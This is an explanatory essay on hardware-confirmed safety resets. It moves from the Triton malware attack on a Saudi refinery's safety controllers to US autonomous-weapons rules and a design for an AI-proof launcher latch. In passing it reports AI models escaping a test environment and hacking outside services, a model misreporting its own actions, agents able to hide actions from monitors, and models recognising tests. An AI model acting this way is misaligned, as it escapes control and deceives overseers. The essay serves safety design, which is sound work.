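The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) that the malware's changes to the controller's firmware (built-in software) existed only in working memory and disappeared after a full reset. A controller that tripped, went through a full reset and then passed every test would look as if it had an intermittent fault. Nobody has established that this happened in June. A reset would not have removed the intruders from the workstation, and with the key in PROGRAM they could have loaded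 the malware again.

A plant cannot always wait for a complete explanation of why a safety controller tripped, because some intermittent faults are never explained and each day of lost production is expensive. It would be more practical to require only that, after an unexplained trip, someone check that the controller has the approved program before the plant restarts. That check costs little compared with a week's shutdown.

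### August: six controllers at once

At 7.43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six Triconex controllers shut the refinery down. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, they handled shutdowns involving the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, and only a small weekend crew was on site. The logs showed that someone had sent configuration changes to the controllers, which should have required a person at the controller to turn the key.

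This time investigators looked beyond the controllers. E&E News reports that engineers found unusual communications between the company's office network and plant workstations that should have been isolated from it. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 percent of the company. Gutmanis, who was on the team, recalled a "state of panic" at the plant.

| | June shutdown | August shutdown |
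|---|---|---|
| Controllers that tripped | One | Six |
| Early diagnosis | Mechanical fault | No settled explanation |
| Scope of the investigation | Mainly the controller | Controllers, workstations and networks |
| Time out of operation | About a week | About ten days |
| Result | Plant restarted with the intruders still in the network | Investigators found the malware |

The August trip came from a check on the redundant processors. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the controllers shut down safely when their code failed validation, which led to the investigation that uncovered the malware. Andy Kling of Schneider Electric, quoted in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017), said that without the shutdown the malware "could have sat on the system for years". His company had an interest in emphasising that its product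 had shut down safely, but the point is fair. The check detected a mismatch between processors, though, so it might have missed an identical alteration in all three.

Investigators disagree about whether the intruders wanted to stop the plant. The Idaho study describes them as triggering the malware on 4 August. The security company FireEye, which investigated the incident, judged with moderate confidence that they had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. Two industry analysts support FireEye's view in Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018), arguing that an attacker who only wants a shutdown can cause one more easily through the ordinary control system. Dragos considered a shutdown the more likely aim of such attacks in general, because physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the plant.

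FireEye's explanation fits the sequence better. The June trip came minutes after the intruders loaded their software, and a second trip exposed them. Disabling a safety controller does not cause an explosion by itself, because something else has to push the process into danger. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had developed another component to do this through the ordinary control system, but nobody has published evidence of one. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it accused of supporting the attack.

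### The key and the network

Investigators agree that the key was in PROGRAM while the plant was operating and that the safety controllers were reachable from the wider plant network. A CISA advisory lists access to the safety network and that key position as requirements for the malware to work.

Plants often connect the two networks because, as Dragos explains, shared wiring costs less and operators can see data from the safety system on their usual screens. Common safety standards allowed this at the time, according to analysts writing in Chemical Processing. But an intruder who reaches the plant network can then reach the safety controllers.

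Kling blamed the customer for not following the security instructions, and said that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's product. Dragos said the same in December 2017, but it had not received all of the malware's files. CISA's 2019 analysis, to which Schneider Electric contributed, identified a previously unknown flaw in the firmware of certain Triconex versions. CISA's analysis is better evidence on this point because it examined the files Dragos lacked. The customer's choices let the intruders reach the controllers, where the flaw gave them far more control than an ordinary program change would have.

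### Turning the key back to RUN

The malware checked the key's position before it loaded anything, so a key in RUN would probably have stopped this version. An analysis in Chemical Processing said it was unclear whether the key alone could have prevented the attack, but called it "very likely". Dragos said that RUN would have made manipulation much less likely.

Once the intruders had altered a controller, however, the key no longer protected it. CISA found that an altered controller would obey the malware's commands from any device on the safety network, even with the key in RUN. An engineer who found the key in PROGRAM and turned it back might reasonably have believed that the controller was protected again, but the intruders could still change its program while the plant was running.

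This was possible because turning the key did not cut the connection. The key's position was an input that the controller's software used when deciding whether to accept a change. The alternative is to put the key in the path that the data takes:

```
Key read by software

workstation ------------------> controller's software ----> program

^
key position ---------------------------+

Key in the data path

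workstation ------[ key ]-----> controller's software ----> program
```

In the upper arrangement, the key works only if the software responds to it correctly. That may be adequate against a mistake, such as an engineer sending a program to the wrong controller, but weak against someone who can replace the software. In the lower arrangement, the software has no part in blocking the data.

### An AND gate instead of a promise by software

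American nuclear regulators had asked for the second arrangement years earlier. The NRC's interim staff guidance *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009), also known as DI&C-ISG-04, covers digital safety systems in nuclear power plants. These systems have redundant parts called divisions, kept independent so that a fault in one does not disable the others.

Under the guidance, hardwired interlocks or the physical disconnection of maintenance equipment should prevent changes to a division's software while that division is operating. An engineer's workstation should be physically unable to make changes in more than one division at a time. Designers can enforce this limit with a removable cable or a key switch. The switch must either physically open the data circuit or interrupt the data through hardwired logic.

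NRC's example of hardwired logic is an electronic AND gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output. The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The key switch controls one input, and the data from the workstation arrives at the other:

```
Data from workstation       1  0  1  1  0  1
Output with key input at 0  0  0  0  0  0  0
Output with key input at 1  1  0  1  1  0  1
```

The gate copies the workstation's data to its output only when the key input is 1. When the key input is 0, the output stays at 0 whatever the workstation sends. The gate contains no software or firmware, so a message cannot reprogram it. To unblock it, someone has to turn the key or tamper with the wiring.

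The guidance states that "Provisions that rely on software to effect the disconnection are not acceptable," though it allows software to record the switch's position or handle the loss of the signal. This distinction follows from another of its requirements, that a division's protection must withstand software errors and corruption originating outside that division. A program that disconnects the workstation can also reconnect it, through a bug or because someone has altered the program. It might then continue to display "disconnected", much as the flags at Machynlleth stayed green.

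Applied to the refinery, a hardwired key would have helped in some situations but not in others:

| Situation | Key read by software | Key in the data path |
|---|---|---|
| Key in RUN, controller unaltered | The software refuses new programs | No data from the workstation arrives |
| Key left in PROGRAM | The software accepts new programs | Data passes through to the software |
| Controller altered, then key turned to RUN | The controller still obeys the intruders | The intruders' commands cannot arrive, but the alteration remains |

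The middle row describes Petro Rabigh before the attack, so replacing the key with an AND gate and leaving it switched on would not have kept the intruders out. With the gate in place, turning the key afterwards would have cut them off, but the altered software would have stayed in the controller and could still have run any harmful instruction that didn't need a further command.

The rule about changing one division at a time might have limited the damage more. If the workstation could have connected to only one controller until someone moved a cable or a key, intruders could not have tampered with six remotely. But a single controller had been enough to shut down the refinery in June.

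If a hardwired key blocks all traffic on a cable that also carries monitoring data, operators lose their readings from the safety system. Designers can avoid this by sending the readings out through a separate device that physically carries data in only one direction. FireEye and another security company, Nozomi Networks, recommended limiting traffic from the safety system to outbound data, which would let operators see the readings without letting anyone on the plant network send commands back.

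The nuclear guidance did not apply to a Saudi refinery, and even for American reactors it described acceptable methods but allowed alternatives. NRC has since closed it and incorporated it into a regulatory guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023). The February 2023 draft of that guide keeps the general bar on sending software instructions to a safety processor while it is in service. The draft does not itself repeat the keylock clause, but it endorses most of a 2016 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It also leaves protection against malicious attacks to separate cybersecurity rules. A physical break in the data path serves both safety and security because it blocks faulty and forged messages alike.

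### Why keys stay in PROGRAM

Kfir, the chief technology officer of the security company Radiflow, writes that operators often leave the key in PROGRAM so that engineers can change controllers remotely. On a large site, this saves a walk for every adjustment. Isolating the safety network is similarly inconvenient, since an engineer has to go to a dedicated workstation. Dragos replies that safety programs should need changing much less often than ordinary control programs. If so, the walk is a minor inconvenience, although it may not seem minor to an engineer making many corrections during commissioning.

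The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises plants to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in PROGRAM. The analysts in Chemical Processing likewise thought that an operator at Petro Rabigh should have received a warning. According to the Idaho study, the controllers' alarms did appear on the operators' screens, but the operators dismissed them because the procedure required only that they acknowledge the alarms once a day.

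The procedure had made the alarm a daily chore. A key left in PROGRAM keeps its alarm on, so operators cannot use the alarm to tell whether an engineer or an intruder is making changes. Therac-25 operators had the same difficulty with that machine's frequent stops. A position alarm is useful only if the key is normally in RUN and staff turn it to PROGRAM only for authorised jobs. Operators could then call the engineer named on the permit, and treat an alarm with no permit as a possible attack.

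The alarm should also not depend entirely on the controller it monitors, because software that can ignore the key could, in principle, report the wrong key position. A second pair of contacts on the key switch, wired to a lamp or a separate alarm panel, would avoid this weakness.

Schneider Electric tells customers to leave the key in PROGRAM only while configuring the controller, and always to remove and secure it. If someone else holds the key, an engineer must ask that person for it before making a change, which an alarm does not require. A supervisor who keeps the keys on a board can see which ones are missing at the end of a shift. But removing a key protects the controller only if the switch is in RUN. The safest lock would release the key only in that position, so every key on the board would mean that its controller was in RUN. A spare key would defeat this safeguard, as it would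 in the robot cell's key exchange.

Good custody of the key also does not protect the controller during an authorised change. The intruders at Petro Rabigh had access to the engineering workstation for more than two months. If the key had normally been in RUN, they could have waited for an engineer to turn it to PROGRAM and then sent their own software from the same workstation. Turning the key would have confirmed that the engineer was present, but not what the workstation was sending. In March 2022 the FBI warned that sophisticated attackers would probably continue to target safety systems from any manufacturer, so plants with other controllers have reason to plan for this too.

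NRC's guidance reduces this risk by requiring the affected safety functions to be bypassed or out of service before anyone sends new instructions to their processor. Returning the controller to service is then also a reset, and engineers can use it to run a physical test. With the furnace shut down and its fuel supply isolated upstream, an engineer could disconnect the flame sensor and check whether the fuel valve closes. The test would reveal a program that no longer responds to a lost flame, but not one that behaves normally until an intruder sends it a command. To guard against that, the engineer also needs to compare the program with an approved copy kept off the network and turn the key to RUN before leaving.

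## AI in United States weapons and command: the rules in 2026

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that operators have a way to stop a weapon, but doesn't require physical confirmation before a halted weapon can fire again. It has no equivalent of Schneider Electric's instructions for the key on its safety controllers. President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026, two months after the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine to allow for AI that starts actions itself.

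### From sensor to weapon

The Pentagon is building more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of them. These ten projects' tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. In June 2026 the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision) to give commanders information faster.

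Suppose such tools are used together to direct an armed drone patrolling a coast. One program combines radar, video and intercepted radio signals, and marks a lorry as a missile launcher. A second program ranks the lorry among other targets and proposes using the drone to strike it. An officer who has seen the lorry only as the software presents it approves the strike on a screen, and a third program sends the order by radio.

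Several events should lock the drone's weapon. The drone has to keep flying, so the lockout covers the weapon and leaves the engine running.

| Reason for the lockout | Data that could release it | How the data could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | Messages start to arrive again | Someone else may be sending them |
| The drone leaves its permitted area | Its navigation receiver shows it back inside | False satellite signals can shift the position it calculates |
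| The target may be friendly | An updated list of friendly units does not include it | The list may be old, or a unit's beacon may have failed |
| A commander withdraws the authority to fire | A new order restores it | The order may be forged, or may be an old one that arrived late |

If the drone's program acts on these data alone, every release is a software-only reset. Even if the officer must approve the release, he or she may be looking at the same data. At Dieburg, the dispatcher reset the axle counter because he believed a display that showed the wrong train.

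### Stopping a weapon under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find, track and rank the candidates. Designers must build both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drone in the example is semi-autonomous because the officer chooses the lorry. It could still count as semi-autonomous even if the officer always approved whatever the program ranked first.

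The directive's requirements on stopping and protecting weapons leave much of the reset to the designer:

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activating and deactivating | Clear procedures for trained operators, and transparent feedback on the system's status | Whether reactivation needs more than a command on a screen |
| Ending an engagement | A weapon that cannot keep to the intended time, area and other limits must stop, or obtain further operator input before continuing | What the operator must check before giving that input |
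| Unintended behaviour | An ability to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems | When and how a system may return to use |
| Tampering | Appropriate system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in hardware and software | Which mechanisms to use, and whether they protect the release |

The directive's rule on ending an engagement is the closest it comes to a rule on resets. If the drone cannot reach the lorry in the time allowed, it must give up or ask the operator. If the operator approves, the engagement would continue, so the same answer would act as both reset and restart, like the P key on the Therac-25. One click could satisfy the rule. The directive does not require a physical step, though a designer may add one as part of "appropriate" safety.

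The Department of Defense's 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09* called for "safeties", while the 2023 version calls for "system safety". A safety is usually a device, such as the pin on Forrestal's rockets, whereas system safety is an engineering discipline. The new wording may therefore be broader, but an inspector can check for a device more easily than for a discipline. The 2023 version also refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, which ranks engineered devices above procedures.

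Factory standards can usually treat a stationary machine as safe, but a locked weapon may leave soldiers undefended. The directive accounts for this in its definition of failure, which covers degraded communications, jamming and spoofing as well as ordinary malfunctions. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Designers of strong links faced a similar choice over whether one wrong signal should disable a weapon.

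Testing could help expose a weak reset. Under the directive, changes to a weapon's "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one operating state to another, may require testers to examine the whole weapon again. For the drone, one such move would be from "locked after losing the link" to "ready to fire". Testers could ask what permits that move, but the directive sets no particular standard of evidence.

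Before fielding, reviewers must also confirm that people can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but the faster a weapon accepts new software, the more its safety depends on controlling who can send that software. The intruders at Petro Rabigh used the same route that engineers used to reprogram the safety controllers. The directive requires repeated cybersecurity testing, but it has no equivalent of the American nuclear regulator's guidance on physically blocking changes.

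Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category. One such category covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it would apply to the drone on the coast but possibly not to a separate planning program that had ranked the lorry.

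The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although many people believe that American policy requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the previous version did not contain the phrase either, and did not ban autonomous weapons.

### From starting an action to monitoring it

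The phrase "human in the loop" appears in the military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. Officials approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the unclassified but nonpublic document, and NDTV carried its account. The doctrine uses the phrase for current systems, in which a person initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

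The two arrangements differ when the officer does nothing. If an officer has to start the action, nothing happens while the officer is busy, the screen is frozen or the link is down. If AI starts the action and the officer monitors it, the action goes ahead in all three cases unless the weapon also needs a continuing sign of consent. The officer's silence is then as misleading as the lack of a warning was on the Cambrian signallers' screen.

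A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine's passage on AI comes from a chapter on the future. But it does not define "critical". If the critical decision is the officer's original approval of the lorry, the drone's software could treat the return of the radio link as permission to carry on.

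The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. One passage suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing data from several platforms. That would help if the platforms had observed the target separately, but not if they relied on the same outdated database.

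### A new directive, due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews after that. The deadline fell no later than the end of September. The new version was still not public then, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an account of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. An unpublished version could exist, since the armed forces had withheld the targeting doctrine from the public two months before the memorandum. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public guide to what designers must do.

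The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition covers switching off a malfunctioning drone but sets no condition for switching it back on. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. An AI program that relays an order is therefore not part of that chain, though the recipient may see only the program and not the person who gave the order.

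The White House also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. A manufacturer therefore could not keep a remote switch that stops a drone, even for safety reasons. The government would have to control the lockout and its release, so the manufacturer could not be an independent party to the decision.

Officials do not always follow existing guidance. In the GAO survey that KJZZ describes, four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, unintended behaviour may never trigger a halt, even if the reset is carefully planned. The survey covered few projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these gaps are. The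 office that helps to teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

The Pentagon has stricter rules for AI that writes software. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Unlocking a weapon would presumably count as such a function. The instruction covers how people build the software, but not whether they should trust a target or a release that the finished software recommends.

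### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has been firmest about nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. This resembles a hardware-confirmed reset, but the law does not specify a physical act, and typing a command might count. The same act requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09.

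The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require:

- supervision by human operators, with a means of intervening or terminating
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
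- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

Manual control would let a person take over from faulty software, but the list, like the directive, does not cover what that person must establish before handing control back.

The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft would not. A president could therefore make the final decision personally, as the draft requires, after AI had selected the targets. The second cockpit switch on Strategic Air Command's bombers had a similar limit.

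Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would show how often operators release halted weapons and how often the original warning was right. Merlin did not supply a full record of this kind for The Smiler. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work under realistic conditions, and that the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

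The House bill has less on human control. It would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a framework in the bill for deploying AI models faster. The Senate draft also favours wider use of autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the draft would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems.

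The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not begun debate because a vote to do so had failed on 14 July by 50 to 46. Democrats opposed starting debate, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the bill's cost. The Senate still had to pass a bill, and both chambers then had to agree on a single text for the president to sign. The rules on manual control and the ban on AI launch decisions were therefore still proposals that negotiators could change or drop.

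### Speed and authentication

Supporters of fewer human steps argue that an enemy will not wait while people complete them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones have caused an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The command was still a concept in mid-October, with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

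The case against requiring an operator's approval is persuasive for defence against a massed missile attack. A crew that had to approve each interception might run out of time, and the missiles that got through would kill people. Directive 3000.09 already allows for this by exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review. Jamming strengthens the case, because an enemy who can cut the link to a drone could disable every weapon that needs an operator's approval.

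Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). According to the targeting doctrine itself, AI analyses intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. A week after the hearing, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported on a letter from Democratic lawmakers who were concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that faulty operations may have resulted.

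Suppose a program proposes 60 targets an hour, and an officer needs five minutes to check each one against a source outside the program. The officer can check 12 an hour, so the other 48 must wait or go forward without that check. Five officers could check all 60, but only if each had access to an outside source. If they looked only at the program's own display, they could approve all 60 without independently checking any of them.

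Some targeting experts draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem and want more AI. NDTV gives the example of an automatic comparison with public maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review. The maps could be a useful second source because they would not come from the targeting system, and the comparison would direct the officer's limited time to doubtful cases. It would be less useful against a mistake that appeared in both the maps and the targeting system. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon over the company's view that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

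The disagreement extends to international rules. At United Nations talks in Geneva in early September, the United States and Russia got several provisions removed from a draft agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Adevărul. These included requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack and that the weapons work predictably and reliably. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules could lead to more harm to civilians and less accountability.

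Both sides argue mainly about the decision to fire, but there is usually more time to decide whether to release a halted weapon. An incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds, whereas a drone that has strayed outside its area can often circle or fly home while someone finds out why. A delay for confirmation is harder to accept when the lockout stops a defensive weapon during an attack, or when jamming repeatedly breaks the link. If a drone's link failed 40 times a day and every failure required a confirmation, its operators would probably learn to confirm without checking, as Therac-25 operators learned to press P.

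## A hardware-confirmed reset for an AI-enabled command chain

In the earlier cases, people or conventional programs cleared the lockouts. In an AI-enabled command chain, the AI may request the reset itself or write the report that persuades an officer to approve it. Unlike a broken gate switch, which can only send the wrong voltage, an AI system can also give reasons for a reset, answer questions about it and try another route if the lockout blocks its task.

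Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that AI agents acted outside their limits several times in 2026, including in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused part of its work and reviewed each workload before resuming it, under written requirements for isolation, network access and monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

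An AI's account of its own actions may also be wrong. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release, was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. An AI can also give a false report without intending to deceive. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that the parts of a battle management system can interact in ways nobody programmed, which could corrupt the system's goals and lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

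### An air-defence battery that locks

In this hypothetical example, an air-defence battery protects an airfield. A radar feeds an AI program, which labels each aircraft, ranks the threats and selects interceptors. A lieutenant supervises from a command post 300 metres from the launcher. Friendly aircraft send coded replies when the battery challenges them, and the air force changes the codes every day. A separate identification receiver, with its own antenna and copy of the codes, also picks up these replies.

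One afternoon the program labels a friendly transport plane as a cruise missile and selects an interceptor. The receiver picks up a valid reply from the same direction, so a comparison circuit locks out the battery. The plane lands two minutes later. The AI then reports to the lieutenant that the aircraft has gone and the identification fault was temporary, and recommends a reset.

The aircraft has gone, but the AI's computer still holds yesterday's codes, so it will probably mislabel the next friendly aircraft too. Directive 3000.09 does not rule out a software-only reset, with which the lieutenant could unlock the battery in one click.

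In the hardware-confirmed version, a latch holds the lockout. This is a relay circuit in the launcher, outside the AI's processor, that interrupts the power for firing interceptors:

```
supply --[trip contact]--+--[key]--[button]----+--[coil]-- return
                         |                     |
                         +--[holding contact]--+

firing power --[power contact]--> launcher's firing circuit
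```

When someone turns the key and presses the button, current reaches the coil, an electromagnet that closes the holding contact and the power contact. The holding contact gives the current a path around the key and the button, so the coil stays on after the person lets go. In a trip, the comparison circuit opens the trip contact, which cuts the current to the coil and opens the other two contacts. They stay open even if the trip contact closes a moment later, because current can reach the coil again only through the key and the button. A power cut also opens them, so the battery is locked when power returns.

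The AI's computer is also wired to the trip contact and can open it, but it is not wired to the key or the button. The AI can therefore lock the launcher but not unlock it. The radar has a separate power supply, so the crew can still track aircraft and warn people on the airfield while the launcher is locked.

The latch can also fail. A surge could weld the power contact shut, leaving the launcher live after a trip. Two relays in series reduce this risk if the circuit checks that both have opened before letting either close again.

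### Finding the cause

Before the reset, the lieutenant needs to know where the transport plane is and why the program mislabelled it. An infrared camera on a mast, wired to its own screen, can help locate the plane. It detects heat instead of radar echoes and uses none of the AI's data. It cannot see through thick cloud, so on some days the lieutenant would have to telephone the control tower.

The camera can't show what caused the mistake, so a technician inspects the AI's computer. She compares its codes with the printed list for the day, finds they are out of date and loads the new ones. She also compares the program with an approved copy, a check that might have exposed the intruders at Petro Rabigh after the first shutdown.

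She then tests the repair. While the computer replays the recorded radar echoes, a handheld transmitter near the antenna sends a friendly reply, and she checks how the program labels the aircraft. The lockout makes this test safe because even if the program selects an interceptor, no firing power reaches the interceptor.

OpenAI followed a similar order in 2026 with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. A test based on the event is more useful than a general self-test, which the battery's computer might pass even with the wrong codes loaded.

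Such a test is weaker evidence if the AI behaves differently during tests. OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The handheld transmitter makes the test a little harder to recognise, because its signal enters through the ordinary antenna. But an AI with access to the camera could still recognise the test if the recorded echoes matched no aircraft in view.

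The technician may also be under pressure to finish quickly. The guidelines for training runs that OpenAI outlined in September 2026 address a similar problem. A member of another team writes a report looking for weaknesses in the safety argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run, according to the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A battery crew could not hold such a review during operations, but its headquarters could hold one before unlocking every battery running the same software.

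### The key and the button

The key to the launcher hangs inside the cabinet that holds the AI's computer, so whoever fetches it must go to the equipment that failed. The technician carries the key to the launcher, checks that no one is working there, turns the key and presses the button. A spring turns the key back when she lets go, so it can't be left in the "on" position. The latch closes, and firing power is available again.

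Security keys, small devices that people use to log in to websites, already contain a simple version of this button. When someone logs in, the website sends a fresh random number to the security key. The key waits for a touch, then signs the number with a secret stored inside it and includes a bit that records the touch. The website checks the signature and the bit. Malicious software on the computer can request a signature, but the key will not produce one until someone touches it.

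A compromised computer can wait until the user expects to touch a security key, then submit a different request. Many security keys have no screen, so the user cannot see what the touch will approve. The launcher's button avoids this problem because its only function is to confirm a reset. If it also confirmed software updates, the AI's computer could display an update prompt while submitting a reset request, and the operator would approve the reset by mistake.

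A touch proves that someone was present, but that person may still have judged badly. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, with advice from a robot. The robot sometimes disagreed with them at random, yet participants reversed their identifications in most of those cases. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike.

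An invented example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose an officer correctly identifies 80 of 100 aircraft, and the AI disagrees with a random half of the identifications, 40 of them correct and 10 wrong. If the officer gives in 60 percent of the time, he or she abandons 24 correct answers and corrects six mistakes, leaving 62 correct instead of the 80 there would have been without the advice.

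These were simulated decisions, and trained crews who face real consequences may behave differently. But the result suggests that having the lieutenant form an opinion before reading the AI's recommendation is not enough, since the participants had also made their own choice first. A better rule is to keep the battery locked whenever the lieutenant's initial opinion and the AI's recommendation disagree. The AI can then add a reason for caution but cannot persuade the lieutenant to disregard an existing one. The crew should also be able to complete the inspection without seeing the AI's explanation, which they can read afterwards when looking for the cause.

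### A display that the AI cannot write to

The lieutenant still needs to know whether the latch is open, what tripped it and where the nearest aircraft are. If this information passed through the AI's computer, a single fault there could both cause the mislabelling and hide it. The battery therefore has a separate display, which takes its data from the identification receiver, the camera and an extra contact on the latch. A one-way link sends a copy of the data to the AI.

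OpenAI's internal systems provide some evidence that this separation is worthwhile. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

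The display should also fail safely. Each reading has a timestamp, and the screen goes blank if the newest reading is more than two seconds old. The signallers on the Cambrian line would have noticed a blank screen much sooner than green flags that had stopped changing.

The separate display can still be wrong. If a friendly aircraft's transponder fails, neither the AI nor the receiver will identify the aircraft as friendly, and the camera may show only a warm dot. In that case the screen should show "unknown", and the crew will need to ask the control tower or the aircraft's own unit.

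### A separate order to arm

The reset has restored firing power, but the launcher still needs an order from headquarters before it can fire. Factory machines separate reset from restart in the same way. Requiring the order also involves someone outside the battery, whose view of the situation may come from other radars.

The order may have to pass through the AI's radio software, where the AI could record it and resend it later. To prevent this, the launcher generates a new random number after every reset. Headquarters includes that number in its order and adds a cryptographic signature. The launcher rejects any order that contains an old number.

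A thief who copied the secret behind the signature could forge an order. Headquarters can reduce this risk by dividing the secret among several cards, so that no single card contains it. One method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Each card holds one point on the line:

| Card | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

Any two cards determine the line and the secret, which is the value of y when x is zero. Someone with only one card can't find the secret, because lines in every direction pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which partial information doesn't narrow down the answer.

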